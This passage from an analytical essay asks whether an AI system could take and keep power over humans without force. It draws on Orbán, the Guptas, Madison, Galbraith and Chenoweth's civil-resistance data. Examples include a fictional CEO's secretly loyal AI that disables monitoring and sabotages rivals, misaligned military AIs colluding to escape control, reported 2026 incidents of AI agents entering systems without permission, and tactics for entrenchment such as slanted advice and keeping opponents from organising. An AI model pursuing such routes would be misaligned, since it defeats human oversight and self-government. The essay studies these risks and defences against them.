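Delegation of this kind has the same weakness as Scheppele's Frankenstate, because each step can be reasonable by itself. It makes sense for one system to score risks, another to draft the contract, and a third to answer the losing bidder's complaint. Someone reviewing any one of these systems might find that it works better than the clerk it replaced, but nobody would be checking whether people still decide who gets the contracts.

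### Acting through someone with lawful authority

An AI system could also use a company, as the Guptas did. A firm whose software collects a country's taxes has a contract, lawyers and regular meetings with officials. Its directors could approve whatever an AI system recommended. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, expects AI managers to become common in companies and AI to enter politics.

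In the most detailed story about this route, a human takes power. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario published in October 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, follows the head of an imaginary company called OpenBrain. It assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they want, that outsiders cannot reliably check those goals, that one company is well ahead of the rest, and that its chief executive wants power.

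The scenario begins in July 2027, when AI does most of OpenBrain's research and the chief executive fears that the government will take over his company. He has private access to a version of its AI that refuses no requests and keeps no logs. On the pretext of investigating spies, he persuades a few compliant employees to switch off some of the monitoring. His AI then trains OpenBrain's next model to be secretly loyal to him, and each model passes this loyalty on to its successor.

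The government sets up an oversight committee that takes away many of the chief executive's formal powers, but it comes too late, because its members get their advice from the disloyal AI. The AI talks them out of claiming more authority and helps persuade Washington to merge rival AI projects into OpenBrain. It also writes the chief executive's speeches, promotes good news about him on social media and quietly sabotages his competitors. A political ally wins the presidency in 2028 and makes him a special adviser. He replaces the other advisers with people loyal to him until he rules in practice while the president keeps the title, as shoguns did under Japanese emperors.

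The AI Futures Project considers a quiet takeover more likely than a military coup, because a coup would cause turmoil and resistance that even a very capable AI would prefer to avoid. Its members put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 percent, assuming AI systems do not take over first. The range is so wide that it mostly reflects uncertainty.

The chief executive is in charge in this story, so it is a human seizure of power. But the group points out that it would look almost the same from outside if the AI were using him and planned to discard him later. He couldn't inspect its goals either, so an AI system with its own aims could follow the same path with a chief executive who believed he was giving the orders.

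The scenario is weaker evidence for a takeover without force because, by late 2028, the AI has hidden vulnerabilities in American autonomous weapons, which it could have used for a coup, and it runs robot factories. The chief executive never needs either, but his rivals might have behaved differently if they had known about them. The early steps, up to the merger of the AI projects, require no such capabilities.

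One commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that influence this subtle could achieve so much, guessing with low confidence that hidden manipulation could raise a chief executive's chance of success at most about tenfold, for example from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Hungary's experience gives this some support. Orbán had years of favourable coverage on state television and in most of the regional press, but voters still removed him once they were angry enough. The scenario's AI would be a far better propagandist than Hungarian state television, though, and nobody can say how much better it would need to be.

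### What backsliders had that an AI system lacks

Orbán had almost every political advantage and the Guptas had almost none, so they are useful models for an AI system, which would fall somewhere between them.

| | Orbán | The Guptas | An AI system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Popular mandate | His own, renewed at three more elections | Zuma's | Some officeholder's |
| Organisation | A disciplined party that could fill thousands of posts | Friends, business partners and the people they helped to appoint | Many copies that could do the work, but people would have to hold the posts |
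| Police | Ordinary enforcement of the laws he passed | Investigators who did little | Ordinary enforcement, while its actions appeared lawful |

A police force of its own is probably the easiest thing for an AI system to do without. Orbán changed the rules first, so the police only had to enforce the law as usual. The Guptas needed the police to do nothing, which is easier to arrange than a mass arrest. An AI system that worked through valid contracts and signed decisions would have the same protection until someone with authority decided the contracts were invalid. On the strict reading of "without physical force", even this ordinary policing counts as force.

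A party is harder to replace. Fidesz could get 263 members of parliament to vote the same way because it decided whether to nominate them again. An AI adviser can't threaten members this way unless it also controls their campaign money or knows their secrets. It might not need to, because if most members asked the same system how to vote, they could vote together without party instructions, and each would believe they had made up their own mind. But any of them could ignore the advice without being punished, and some would do so just to be different.

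An AI system would need a mandate above all, because lawful authority has to begin with someone the law recognises. The Guptas show that borrowing another person's mandate, in their case Zuma's, can be enough to direct billions in public spending, but they lost it as soon as he lost power.

An AI system might avoid that weakness because, unlike a family with one friend in office, it could work for both sides. Suppose Fidesz and Tisza had both used the same system to write their laws, brief their candidates and vet their appointees. The 2026 election would still have changed the government, but the new ministers would have kept consulting the system. Political parties tend to distrust anything their opponents rely on, so a system would probably need a long record of helping both before either felt safe using it.

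## Rival institutions as an obstacle

An AI system that both main political parties trusted would still face judges, state governments, newspapers, unions, competing companies and other countries. Each of these can be a *countervailing power*, meaning an independent body able and motivated to check another. If there are enough of them, an AI system might win over several institutions and still never control a country. This protection works only if the rivals remain independent once they all use AI themselves.

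### Why rivals protect people

James Madison gave the classic argument in *The Federalist*, No. 51, a 1788 essay defending the proposed United States Constitution. To prevent a "gradual concentration" of power in one branch of government, he proposed giving the people who run each branch both the legal means and the personal motives to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. For this to work, the branches should have as little say as possible over one another's appointments and pay. Fidesz circumvented a protection of this kind in Hungary by choosing the judges who were supposed to restrain it.

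Madison's constitutional design relies on officials who guard their own powers. A senator resists a president partly because she would have less power if he got his way. An AI system that wrote her briefings might not weaken that motive, but it could leave her unable to tell what the president was doing.

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith applied a similar idea to markets in *American Capitalism* (1952) and called it countervailing power. Economists had expected competition between sellers to keep prices down, but a few large firms dominated many American industries. Galbraith argued that strong buyers and strong unions often restrained those firms instead. A retail chain like Sears, Roebuck could buy tyres for much less than a small garage paid, because no tyre maker wanted to lose such a large customer. He thought countervailing power tended to appear where people needed it, since the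 weaker side of a market gains by organising, although governments sometimes had to help.

George Stigler, who later described regulatory capture, objected in 1954 that two powerful organisations have no obvious reason to fight for everyone else's benefit and might share the gains instead. Galbraith accepted that this happens during inflation, when a firm can give its union a pay rise and pass the cost on to customers. An economy growing quickly because of AI might have the same problem. A government that collected more tax from AI-run firms every year would have little reason to oppose them, and neither would a union whose pension fund owned shares in them.

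Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that people have to keep rebuilding the balance between state and society. In their account, liberty needs a state strong enough to enforce laws and a society organised enough to control the state. If the state becomes more capable, society has to keep up, or the country slides towards despotism. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. On this view, courts and unions that were strong enough before AI would not stay strong enough without adapting. If a tax office began using AI to examine every payment in the country, for example, citizens would need to become much better at scrutinising its work.

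### How rivals could stop a quiet takeover

Anyone who tries to take power lawfully has to get past *veto points*, where someone can block a decision. Hungary had few, because a single chamber could rewrite the constitution. In the United States, an amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then approval by 38 of the 50 state legislatures. An AI system might persuade some of these legislatures, but persuading so many would be hard, especially with opponents campaigning in every state.

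Veto points protect whatever already exists, though, and this can help an AI system. A company that gradually takes over a country's payments under ordinary contracts needs no amendment and perhaps no new law. Removing it does require a law, which its allies can block by holding one veto point.

Rivals also have reasons to expose one another. An opposition party can win votes by revealing that a minister copies out whatever her software recommends, a newspaper can win readers, and a competing software company can win the contract. Suppose ten such bodies each have a 20 percent chance of noticing that an AI system has slanted its advice to the government. If they look independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is

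1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 percent.

AI could make rival institutions a stronger obstacle. For example, a ministry could pay one company to check the advice of another company's AI system, and the checker would have a commercial reason to find mistakes.

Other countries are a further obstacle, because a system that controlled one government would not have disempowered humanity. People can move abroad with their savings and evidence, and a newspaper that closes in one country can publish from another. Neighbouring states can also keep human officials in charge and show that this arrangement still works. But leaving can be easier for an AI-run firm than for its customers. If a government threatens to regulate it, the firm can move its legal home and keep selling its services over the internet.

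### Conflict and backlash

These mechanisms depend on people who are willing to use them, and the philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks that accounts of gradual disempowerment mostly leave such people out. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he examines the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who expects many smaller harms from AI to accumulate until society collapses. Both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. Jedlička argues that the same harms would also lead people to organise, which could slow the process, reverse it or turn it in a new direction.

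Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules about AI. Jedlička thinks many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers.

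He also points out that people respond to what they believe is happening. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, if a company dismisses a thousand people because of bad management but the public blames AI, the dismissals could start a movement against AI.

Jedlička also expects the results to vary between countries. He suggests that the European Union, with its emphasis on workers' rights and social security, may absorb job losses more easily than the United States. The Chinese Communist Party has a tight hold on the economy and could restrict AI by other means. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues fear. A China in which the Party kept control of AI would not be free, but humans there would still decide how their civilisation develops.

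Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that people would lose power without resisting, but he doesn't show that resistance would succeed. The Luddites lost, and Parliament made breaking the machines a capital crime. Jedlička also expects AI to have defenders, whom he calls "AI-loyalists", including employees of AI companies and others whose income depends on them. These loyalists would have plenty of money and political influence. The campaign by users to bring back GPT-4o suggests that emotional attachment to AI could create more of them.

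Conflict would also make it harder to call the outcome disempowerment without force. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues assume an AI-enhanced security apparatus would prevent a revolution. If people remained powerless because they feared that apparatus, the outcome would not count as "without physical force" on the strict reading. Backlash is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that AI could disempower humanity peacefully than to the claim that it could do so at all.

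### When every rival depends on the same AI

The ten bodies in the earlier calculation might all use AI to study the government's advice. If eight of them used the same system, they would all miss the slant whenever it did, so they would be no better than one observer. That would leave three independent chances of noticing the slant, and the probability that at least one body noticed would fall from 89 percent to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. If all ten used the same system, the probability would be 20 percent, and it could be close to zero if that system had also written the advice.

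Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, explains in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) why rivals might end up in this position even if they wanted to stay independent. She compares AI to cars, which police need to catch criminals who have them. Software developers already rely on AI to find and repair security flaws, since AI can now discover so many. Auditors may come to need AI to detect fraud that AI makes possible. Eventually every army might depend on AI for protection against other armies' AI. Each institution would adopt AI for its own defence, and together they would lose the ability to function without it.

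A few companies already control much of the supply of AI chips and computing power. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the computing power used for AI. These companies have leverage because they could refuse to supply a customer, but a chipmaker can't easily decide what a chatbot tells a minister. Concentration among the companies that train AI models matters more for that kind of influence.

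Cotra thinks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and she describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable. A ministry that distrusted one company could currently switch to a rival. She worries that AI might begin to speed up AI research itself. A company that was three months ahead could then develop a system far more capable than any other, and the only adequate defence against that system might be the system itself. If its makers had trained it to be loyal to them, she writes, the government would be full of something like foreign double agents.

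Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that AI systems could seize military power through dependence on AI. Part of her argument depends on gradual progress, which would give other companies time to catch up and governments time to react. But a system that worked only by steering advice, audits and news would not need military power.

Cotra considers keeping several companies equally advanced, but a closer race would leave each of them less time to make its AI safe. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, so that none has exclusive access to the best AI, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Outsiders would need to verify that companies followed both rules. The second rule would be more effective against a chief executive who wanted power than against an AI that had learned to fake obedience.

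### When rivalry makes things worse

Competition can push institutions to give up control because, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, those that delegate to AI will displace those that don't. The companies that develop AI are under the same pressure. In *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, Sharma and Monalisa discuss the resignation of former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon and observe that a company can know it is moving too fast and still not slow down, because a competitor won't. Each company can think of itself as responsible even though the race as a whole is irresponsible.

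Competition between countries can eliminate rival institutions within them. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* describes a scenario in which the United States merges all its AI projects to compete with China. The merged project might compete more effectively, but no other American company could then expose its mistakes or offer the government a second opinion.

Separate AI systems might also stop acting as rivals. Cotra imagines that the systems running the American and Chinese militaries are both badly misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers did not intend. They might cooperate to disempower both governments even if their goals differed, because each would benefit from escaping human control. She thinks this is more plausible because companies are likely to train such systems in broadly similar ways.

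That sort of cooperation would be difficult. The systems would have to contact each other without their operators noticing, and each would have to trust the other not to report the plan. A system that reported it might earn its operators' confidence and more authority. Cooperation seems more likely if both sides use copies of one model, since copies may have the same goals and can probably predict one another's choices. A government that buys its second opinion from the same company as its first therefore risks getting systems that share blind spots and are more willing to cooperate with each other.

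Even independent institutions may fail to react if no single change is large enough. Suppose a parliament reviews any ministry that transfers more than 5 percent of its decisions to software in a year. A ministry that transfers 3 percent a year never triggers a review, but after fifteen years software makes 45 percent of its decisions. A company's total influence can also stay hidden if each regulator looks at only one part of it, as with Scheppele's Frankenstate.

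Power could therefore shift without any event that would set off mass protests. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar describes a future in which a handful of people decide the political questions that matter. Elections could go on as before. Madison's ambitious officials would still defend their offices, but they would no longer have a say in the important decisions.

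### Whether a government would stop a company

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an article for Forethought's newsletter, estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company account for about 8 of those 23 percentage points. A company would have to get past its own government, which could notice that it was becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

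Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that a private company is less likely to become something like a world government than a project run by one or more states, because the company's home government starts with far more military and police power and can monitor what the company does.

The estimates from nonplus are partly gut feeling and partly the output of a simple model based on more detailed gut feelings. They also assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them want. They therefore cover people using AI to take power, and give little direct evidence about AI systems taking power for themselves. A government might recognise and arrest an ambitious chief executive but fail to notice that the system advising its own officials had aims that nobody gave it.

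The reason nonplus gives for the low figure is still useful. A government can stop a company only if it notices the danger, wants to act and is strong enough. An AI system without weapons can do little about a government's strength, so it would have to stop the government from noticing or wanting to act. Most of the risk in the estimates comes from routes that involve a head of government. One of the two largest routes is an alliance between a democratic leader and a leading AI company, in which the institution best able to stop the company would be working with it.

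### What institutions did after the 2026 break-ins

Starting in July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic accessed outside computer systems, including government websites, without permission. These incidents fell far short of AI governing a country, but they gave rival institutions an obvious reason to act.

The companies took some steps that nobody required. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had delayed the first main stage of its next model's training (pretraining) by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (post reproduced in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, 2026). Six weeks is a substantial delay if competitors are only a few months behind, so competition does not rule out all restraint. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and could have ended it at any time.

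The White House preferred voluntary measures too. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of several of the largest AI companies signed an accord they called "morally binding". Görgen's *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (2026) explains that the accord recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' boards. No public authority receives the reports or can impose penalties. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down because he considers the technology vital to American interests, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

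Another part of the same government, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took a different approach. One day after the accord, Ruberry (2026) reported in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating the AI companies. The FTC had begun its inquiry that summer, and the break-ins may not have been the original reason for it. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and marketing. The demands were compulsory and ran to more than 50 pages each, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also planned to make senior executives testify under oath.

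So it took about three months from the first break-ins for a public body to demand something the companies could not lawfully refuse. Even then, the demands required them only to provide information, not to change how they trained or tested AI. The FTC can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, as it has done when firms failed to protect customers' data, but a lawsuit would take longer. Its independence is also uncertain. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested in September that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack outsiders. But he also belongs to a White House task force that, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, is more interested in American leadership in AI than in regulation. Madison wanted officials to have personal motives for resisting the other branches, and an official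 who serves on the president's task force may have fewer.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection law. The suit appears to concern young people's safety and mental health and was not a response to the break-ins, but it shows that American states can challenge an AI company without waiting for the federal government.

Congress had public support for doing more. In a poll that CBS News cites, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Yet on 22 November Representative Yassamin Ansari was still urging her colleagues to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In his post eight days later, Amodei proposed principles for a future law, including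 a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

Foreign governments had even less influence over the American companies. Görgen describes the governments of the Global South as bystanders. The European Union and China had binding AI rules before the incidents, but these limit what companies can do in the European and Chinese markets and would not necessarily apply to a test inside an American laboratory.

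The strongest restraint may have come from security officials. Mint's *Anthropic isn't the end of man*, an opinion column, quotes a journalist who thinks government intervention is making it harder for Anthropic to release its best models. The column predicts that Washington will strictly control who can use more powerful models. This supports Forethought's view that a state that feels threatened can restrain a company. But a company that can't sell its best model can still use it internally, which is the kind of exclusive access that Cotra wants to prevent.

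These reactions are probably faster than any response to quiet influence would be. A company that finds intruders in its network knows something is wrong and has good reason to report it, but a ministry that follows slanted advice may never discover there is anything to investigate.

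## Whether power gained without force can be kept

An AI system that had gained power through persuasion, wealth and lawful authority could keep it only by preventing people from discovering its influence, or by keeping control after they discovered it and most of them wanted humans back in charge. Its influence could go undiscovered for some time. A ministry, for example, could follow slanted advice for years without noticing.

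### What people could still do

People could vote for a party that promised to return the budget and the courts to human officials, as Hungarians voted out a government that had spent sixteen years rewriting the rules in its favour. If the system held its wealth through companies, the new government could expropriate them, as Mexico did to foreign oil companies in 1938. The companies organised a boycott, but no foreign army intervened, and Mexico kept the oil and later paid compensation.

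Workers could also strike, and officials could ignore the system's recommendations. Engineers at an electricity company could disconnect the data centres where the system runs. Most data centres have diesel generators, but these usually hold only enough fuel for a day or two, and lorry drivers could refuse to bring more. Copies abroad would keep running, so other countries would have to help.

Nearly all of these responses need many people to act together, and often to make some sacrifice. There is a good deal of evidence on how often people have managed this against rulers with armies.

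### How often civil resistance succeeds

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2008) tested whether nonviolent campaigns achieve more than armed ones, using every major campaign found between 1900 and 2006. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), Erica Chenoweth began as a sceptic and set strict rules to avoid overstating success. The dataset's 323 campaigns each had at least 1,000 participants and aimed to overthrow a government or end foreign rule, not just win reforms. A campaign counted as a success only if it reached its goal within a year of its peak and without material aid from abroad. India's independence movement counted as a partial success, because the British took longer than a year to leave.

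Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 628 campaigns up to 2019, of which 325 were mainly nonviolent. The results for the 565 that had ended were:

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

Chenoweth's explanation is that nonviolent campaigns attract more people from more parts of society, so they are more likely to win over the soldiers, officials and business owners who keep a ruler in place. In Belgrade in 2000, police outside the presidential palace ignored an order to fire on a crowd demanding that Slobodan Milošević leave power. Some said later that they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd.

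In a 2013 talk, Chenoweth said that no government had withstood a campaign in which 3.5 percent of the population took part at its peak, a finding activists now call the 3.5% rule. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls it a tendency, not a law. A movement in Bahrain from 2011 to 2014 failed although more than 6 percent of the population joined it. Most successful movements never reached 3.5 percent, so the figure isn't a minimum either. It describes past campaigns, and organisers who reach it without wider public support may still lose.

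Campaigns have also become less likely to succeed. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 65 percent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 percent of the time after 2010, while the rate for violent campaigns fell to 8 percent. In 2020 Chenoweth mainly blamed changes in the nonviolent movements for their decline. Average peak participation had fallen from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent. Organisers relied more on street marches than on strikes, and they used social media, which made them easier to monitor. More than half of the nonviolent movements in the 2010s had a violent fringe, compared with about a third in earlier decades.

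Five years later, Harvard Magazine reported that Chenoweth saw the fall in defections, especially among security forces, as even more significant than the reliance on street protest. Governments now train soldiers and police not to sympathise with crowds, remove officers whose loyalty is in doubt, and sometimes bring in foreigners, as when Saudi Arabia sent troops to Bahrain. In *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?*, Maksimovic and Raqib (2026) blame governments for modernising repression and movements for mistaking visibility for leverage.

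Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, re-examined the original study and concluded that it had misreported some results and that others changed under modest, reasonable changes to the statistical model. They found no clear basis for a large advantage of nonviolence over violence, but also no evidence that nonviolence backfires. The comparison matters less here, because unarmed people have often removed governments that had armies, whether or not violence works equally well.

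### Would an unarmed ruler be easier to remove?

An AI system that ruled without force would lack the tool that other rulers use most often against challengers. According to Peace Science Digest, 92 percent of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 met some lethal violence, up from 80 percent between 1900 and 2006. If unarmed people can defeat a third or a half of the governments that shoot at them, they ought to do better against a ruler that can't use force.

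This reasoning has an important gap, because the dataset includes only campaigns that at least 1,000 people joined. It therefore doesn't count societies that wanted change but never organised, and an AI system's best chance of keeping power would be to prevent people from organising. Campaigns have also usually tried to remove a person, and there would be no office-holder to remove if an AI system held power by advising every ministry.

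Elected governments that weaken democracy are a closer comparison, since they mostly gain power lawfully. Harvard Magazine describes a study of 96 such episodes between 1900 and 2019, of which nearly 70 percent ended in authoritarian rule. But most countries that became authoritarian later turned back toward democracy, especially in the last thirty years. Power gained this way often lasts for years but is rarely permanent. An AI system might keep it longer, because it might not age, die or quarrel with its allies as human rulers do.

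*Lock-in* is a state of affairs that those living under it can no longer reverse. To achieve it, an AI system would have to prevent the kind of recovery that most of these countries eventually made. It might try to do so without force by making people dependent, letting their skills disappear, removing their wish to object, keeping opponents apart, or replacing the people who could refuse to cooperate.

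### Dependence that costs too much to end

As the shutdown calculation showed, a country that relies heavily on AI-run firms may find it too costly to switch them off overnight. But it could also end the dependence slowly. Suppose AI-run firms produce 70 percent of output and a new government replaces them at a rate of 5 percentage points a year. The work would take 14 years. With elections every four years, the government would have to win three more, and if it had a 60 percent chance each time, it would finish with a probability of

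0.6³ ≈ 22 percent.

The plan would probably fail. But if a new government tried every 14 years with the same 22 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeded would be 1 − 0.78⁵, or about 70 percent. This assumes that a failed attempt doesn't make the next one harder, which is optimistic, since the firms would have time to prepare and voters might remember only the higher prices.

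On the strict reading, which rules out force by anyone, an AI system can keep power through dependence only while everyone able to end that dependence is unwilling to accept the resulting harm. The system could not defend itself by threatening to let patients die in a hospital it had a duty to supply, because that would be a threat of physical force. On the proxy reading, human police could also use force to protect the data centres from people willing to accept the harm.

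### Skills that nobody has any more

If people stop training for work that AI does, a country may later want to take that work back and be unable to. The United States once lost a skill like this. Until about 1989 it made a secret material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank. When it needed more in the 2000s, most of the people who had made it had retired or left, and they had kept few records. Engineers spent years and tens of millions of dollars learning to make it again, partly because the original process had depended on an impurity that nobody had known was important.

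People can usually recover lost skills if they have time, money and some surviving knowledge. Running an electricity grid or a tax system is harder to relearn than a single manufacturing process, but a country could practise while the AI system kept working. For example, thousands of people could study grid control for ten years before anyone switched the AI off.

An AI system could slow the recovery of lost skills. If it also taught the courses, it could train engineers who passed every test but couldn't handle an emergency. It could argue each year that the training budget would do more good if spent on hospitals. But without force it couldn't prevent a determined government from hiring foreign teachers or going back to the old manuals. Lost skills make dependence harder to end, but they don't by themselves create lock-in, in either sense of the term.

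### People who no longer want to object

If people were content with AI rule, an AI system wouldn't need to defend itself against them. This is the third dimension of power that Lukes described, and it fits the strict reading best because there is no resistance to put down by force. Habit would help the system keep power, as La Boétie thought it helped tyrants. People born under AI rule might find it odd for a minister to write her own budget.

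Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture, which would make it harder for people to organise. An assistant that had talked to someone every day since childhood would have far more opportunity to shape what they wanted than a chatbot in a laboratory study. Nobody has tested influence of that kind. The measured effects of single conversations are much weaker, and most fade within a year.

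An AI system could also influence nearly everyone and still have opponents. If it kept 99.9 percent of a country of ten million people content, 10,000 would still object. That is far below 3.5 percent, but it is more people than many countries employ to run their electricity grid, and some of the objectors might work on the grid.

A population that heard the arguments against AI rule, understood them and still preferred it may not be disempowered at all. A population that accepted AI rule only because it never heard those arguments is more clearly disempowered, but its contentment is also more fragile, since it might not survive exposure to the arguments through even one honest foreign newspaper.

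### Opponents who cannot find one another

Under the threshold model, a system that ran the country's messaging service could stop an uprising by hiding the first rebels from everyone else. Chenoweth warns that reliance on digital organising already helps governments single out dissidents.

But people can organise without phones. Harvard Magazine describes how James Lawson, who planned sit-ins for the American civil rights movement, spent months visiting people at home and listening to them before any action began. People can also meet at a regular time and place. In Leipzig in 1989, East Germans who opposed the government knew others would be at a church for the Monday evening prayers, so they didn't need to send messages. The secret police, which had around 90,000 employees and many informers, knew about the meetings too. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through the city, and the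 security forces let them.

An AI system might know far more than the East German secret police did, but knowing about a meeting would not be enough to stop it. On the strict reading, the system could spread rumours that the organisers were frauds, offer them good jobs in another city, or arrange a free concert at the same time as the meeting. These tricks might delay a movement for years. They would work less well once people had seen through a few of them, and a crowd that already knew where to meet would be hard to mislead.

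On the proxy reading, where people may use force on the system's behalf, keeping opponents apart works much better. The system could tell the police whom to arrest while a movement had only twelve members, and after one arrest the other eleven would probably be frightened into giving up. The system would then depend on the police continuing to make arrests that they might privately think were wrong.

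### Replacing the people who might refuse

If a ruler is threatened when officials, workers and police refuse to cooperate, he could try to need fewer of them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines this possibility in the most detail, focusing on how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a state. It argues that AI could end a leader's reliance on soldiers, officials and workers by giving him a workforce loyal only to him.

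In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president deploys AI systems across the government and insists that they put his instructions first, with only minimal checks on whether those instructions are legal. Journalists protest and some officials resign, but the courts allow it. The AI systems then carry out improper orders that human officials might have refused or leaked to the press. This is most dangerous in bodies meant to check the president, such as an electoral commission.

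Forethought expects that strikes and civil disobedience could then become ineffective, and that the new ruler could replace even the allies who helped him. He might stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems pursue his goals far into the future. Forethought notes that AI systems with their own goals could also pretend to obey him and take power later.

All of this assumes AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025. The systems would have to surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, and control robots that could fully replace soldiers and manual workers. Forethought considered this plausible within five or ten years but noted wide disagreement.

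Much of the argument also concerns physical force. Forethought describes four ways to carry out a coup with military AI: giving one leader command of the machines, building a secret loyalty into them, hacking them, and secretly manufacturing a private force. All four end with someone commanding armed machines, so they aren't evidence either way about whether rulers can do without force.

The more conventional routes are closer to the question, though they also involve force. In one, a head of state wins elections with the help of superhuman political advice and selectively prosecutes his opponents, but he also stages a cyberattack on his own country's infrastructure and blames a foreign power. In another, officers hack the AI adviser that most of the military uses so that it falsely tells its users the coup already has broad support. The rest of the army then stays out of the way without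 being threatened, but the plotters still have to seize government buildings.

Without armed machines, AI would mostly replace people who work at desks. A strike by tax officials would achieve little if software assessed and collected taxes, but a strike by nurses would still matter, because replacing them would take robots as well as software. In February 2020, as Chenoweth recounts, hospital workers in Hong Kong stopped work to demand that the government close the border with mainland China during the coronavirus outbreak, and the government shut all but three checkpoints.

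Police are the hardest group for an AI system to replace while still ruling without force. On the strict reading, it can't use police at all. On the proxy reading, it can use human police, but they could refuse to act, and replacing them with robots would put weapons under the system's command. Complete replacement therefore fails on both readings. Partial replacement works on both, because officials who have lost their jobs can no longer refuse to do them, but the system still depends on nurses, electricians and others who do physical work.

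| Candidate for lock-in | Strict reading | Proxy reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dependence too costly to end | Works while everyone able to end it minds the cost | Works for longer, because police can stop those who don't |
| Lost skills | Only delays recovery | Only delays recovery |
| People who no longer want to object | Works if nearly everyone stays content, which no study has shown to be possible | Works with somewhat less contentment |
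| Opponents who cannot find one another | Weak, because people can meet in person | Works while police obey |
| Replacing people who might refuse | Works for office jobs only | The same, since replacing police would need armed machines |

### The determined minority

If physical force is strictly ruled out, an AI system would have to rely on persuasion, money and law, which have no effect on someone who doesn't believe the arguments, want the money or recognise the law. If thirty such people set out to wreck a data centre, the system can send them messages, offer them more money and win a court order against them. When they ignore all of this, someone has to stop them physically or let them do it. Any ruler that lasts long enough will probably meet people like this, so lasting rule seems to require somebody willing to use force.

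This is a strong objection, and it doesn't depend on how intelligent the system is, because a better argument can't persuade a person who refuses to listen. The system could build high fences, which arguably use no force against anyone, but an unguarded fence only slows people down.

The best reply is that the minority must also be large enough, or well enough placed, to matter. Most governments already live with people who reject them completely. In April 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at an electricity substation near San Jose, California, and escaped. The attack cost more than $15 million, but the grid operators rerouted power from elsewhere and avoided a major blackout. The network could do without that substation, so no guard had to stop the attackers. An AI system with copies in two hundred data centres might likewise lose one to saboteurs and have time to repair it.

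Other attackers have done much more damage. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in North Carolina left about 45,000 customers without electricity, some for days. Even that attack harmed only one county and did not threaten the state's government.

A small resistance movement can make up for its size by targeting the right institutions. *A dynamic model of nonviolent resistance strategy* (Chenoweth, Hocking and Marks, 2022) simulates how protest movements win defections. Targeting the institutions that support a ruler produced more defections than mass recruitment, even when the campaign was small. It worked best when activists knew which of the ruler's supporters were least loyal. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but it makes sense, since a few engineers in an electricity company's control room could disrupt a data centre more than thousands of protesters outside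 it.

An AI system that knew this would try not to rely on any small group. It could spread its computers over many countries and suppliers, pay grid engineers especially well, and automate as many control-room jobs as possible. Each precaution reduces the number of people who could do serious harm, but all three could fail together if discontent became widespread, because some of the people in the control rooms would share it.

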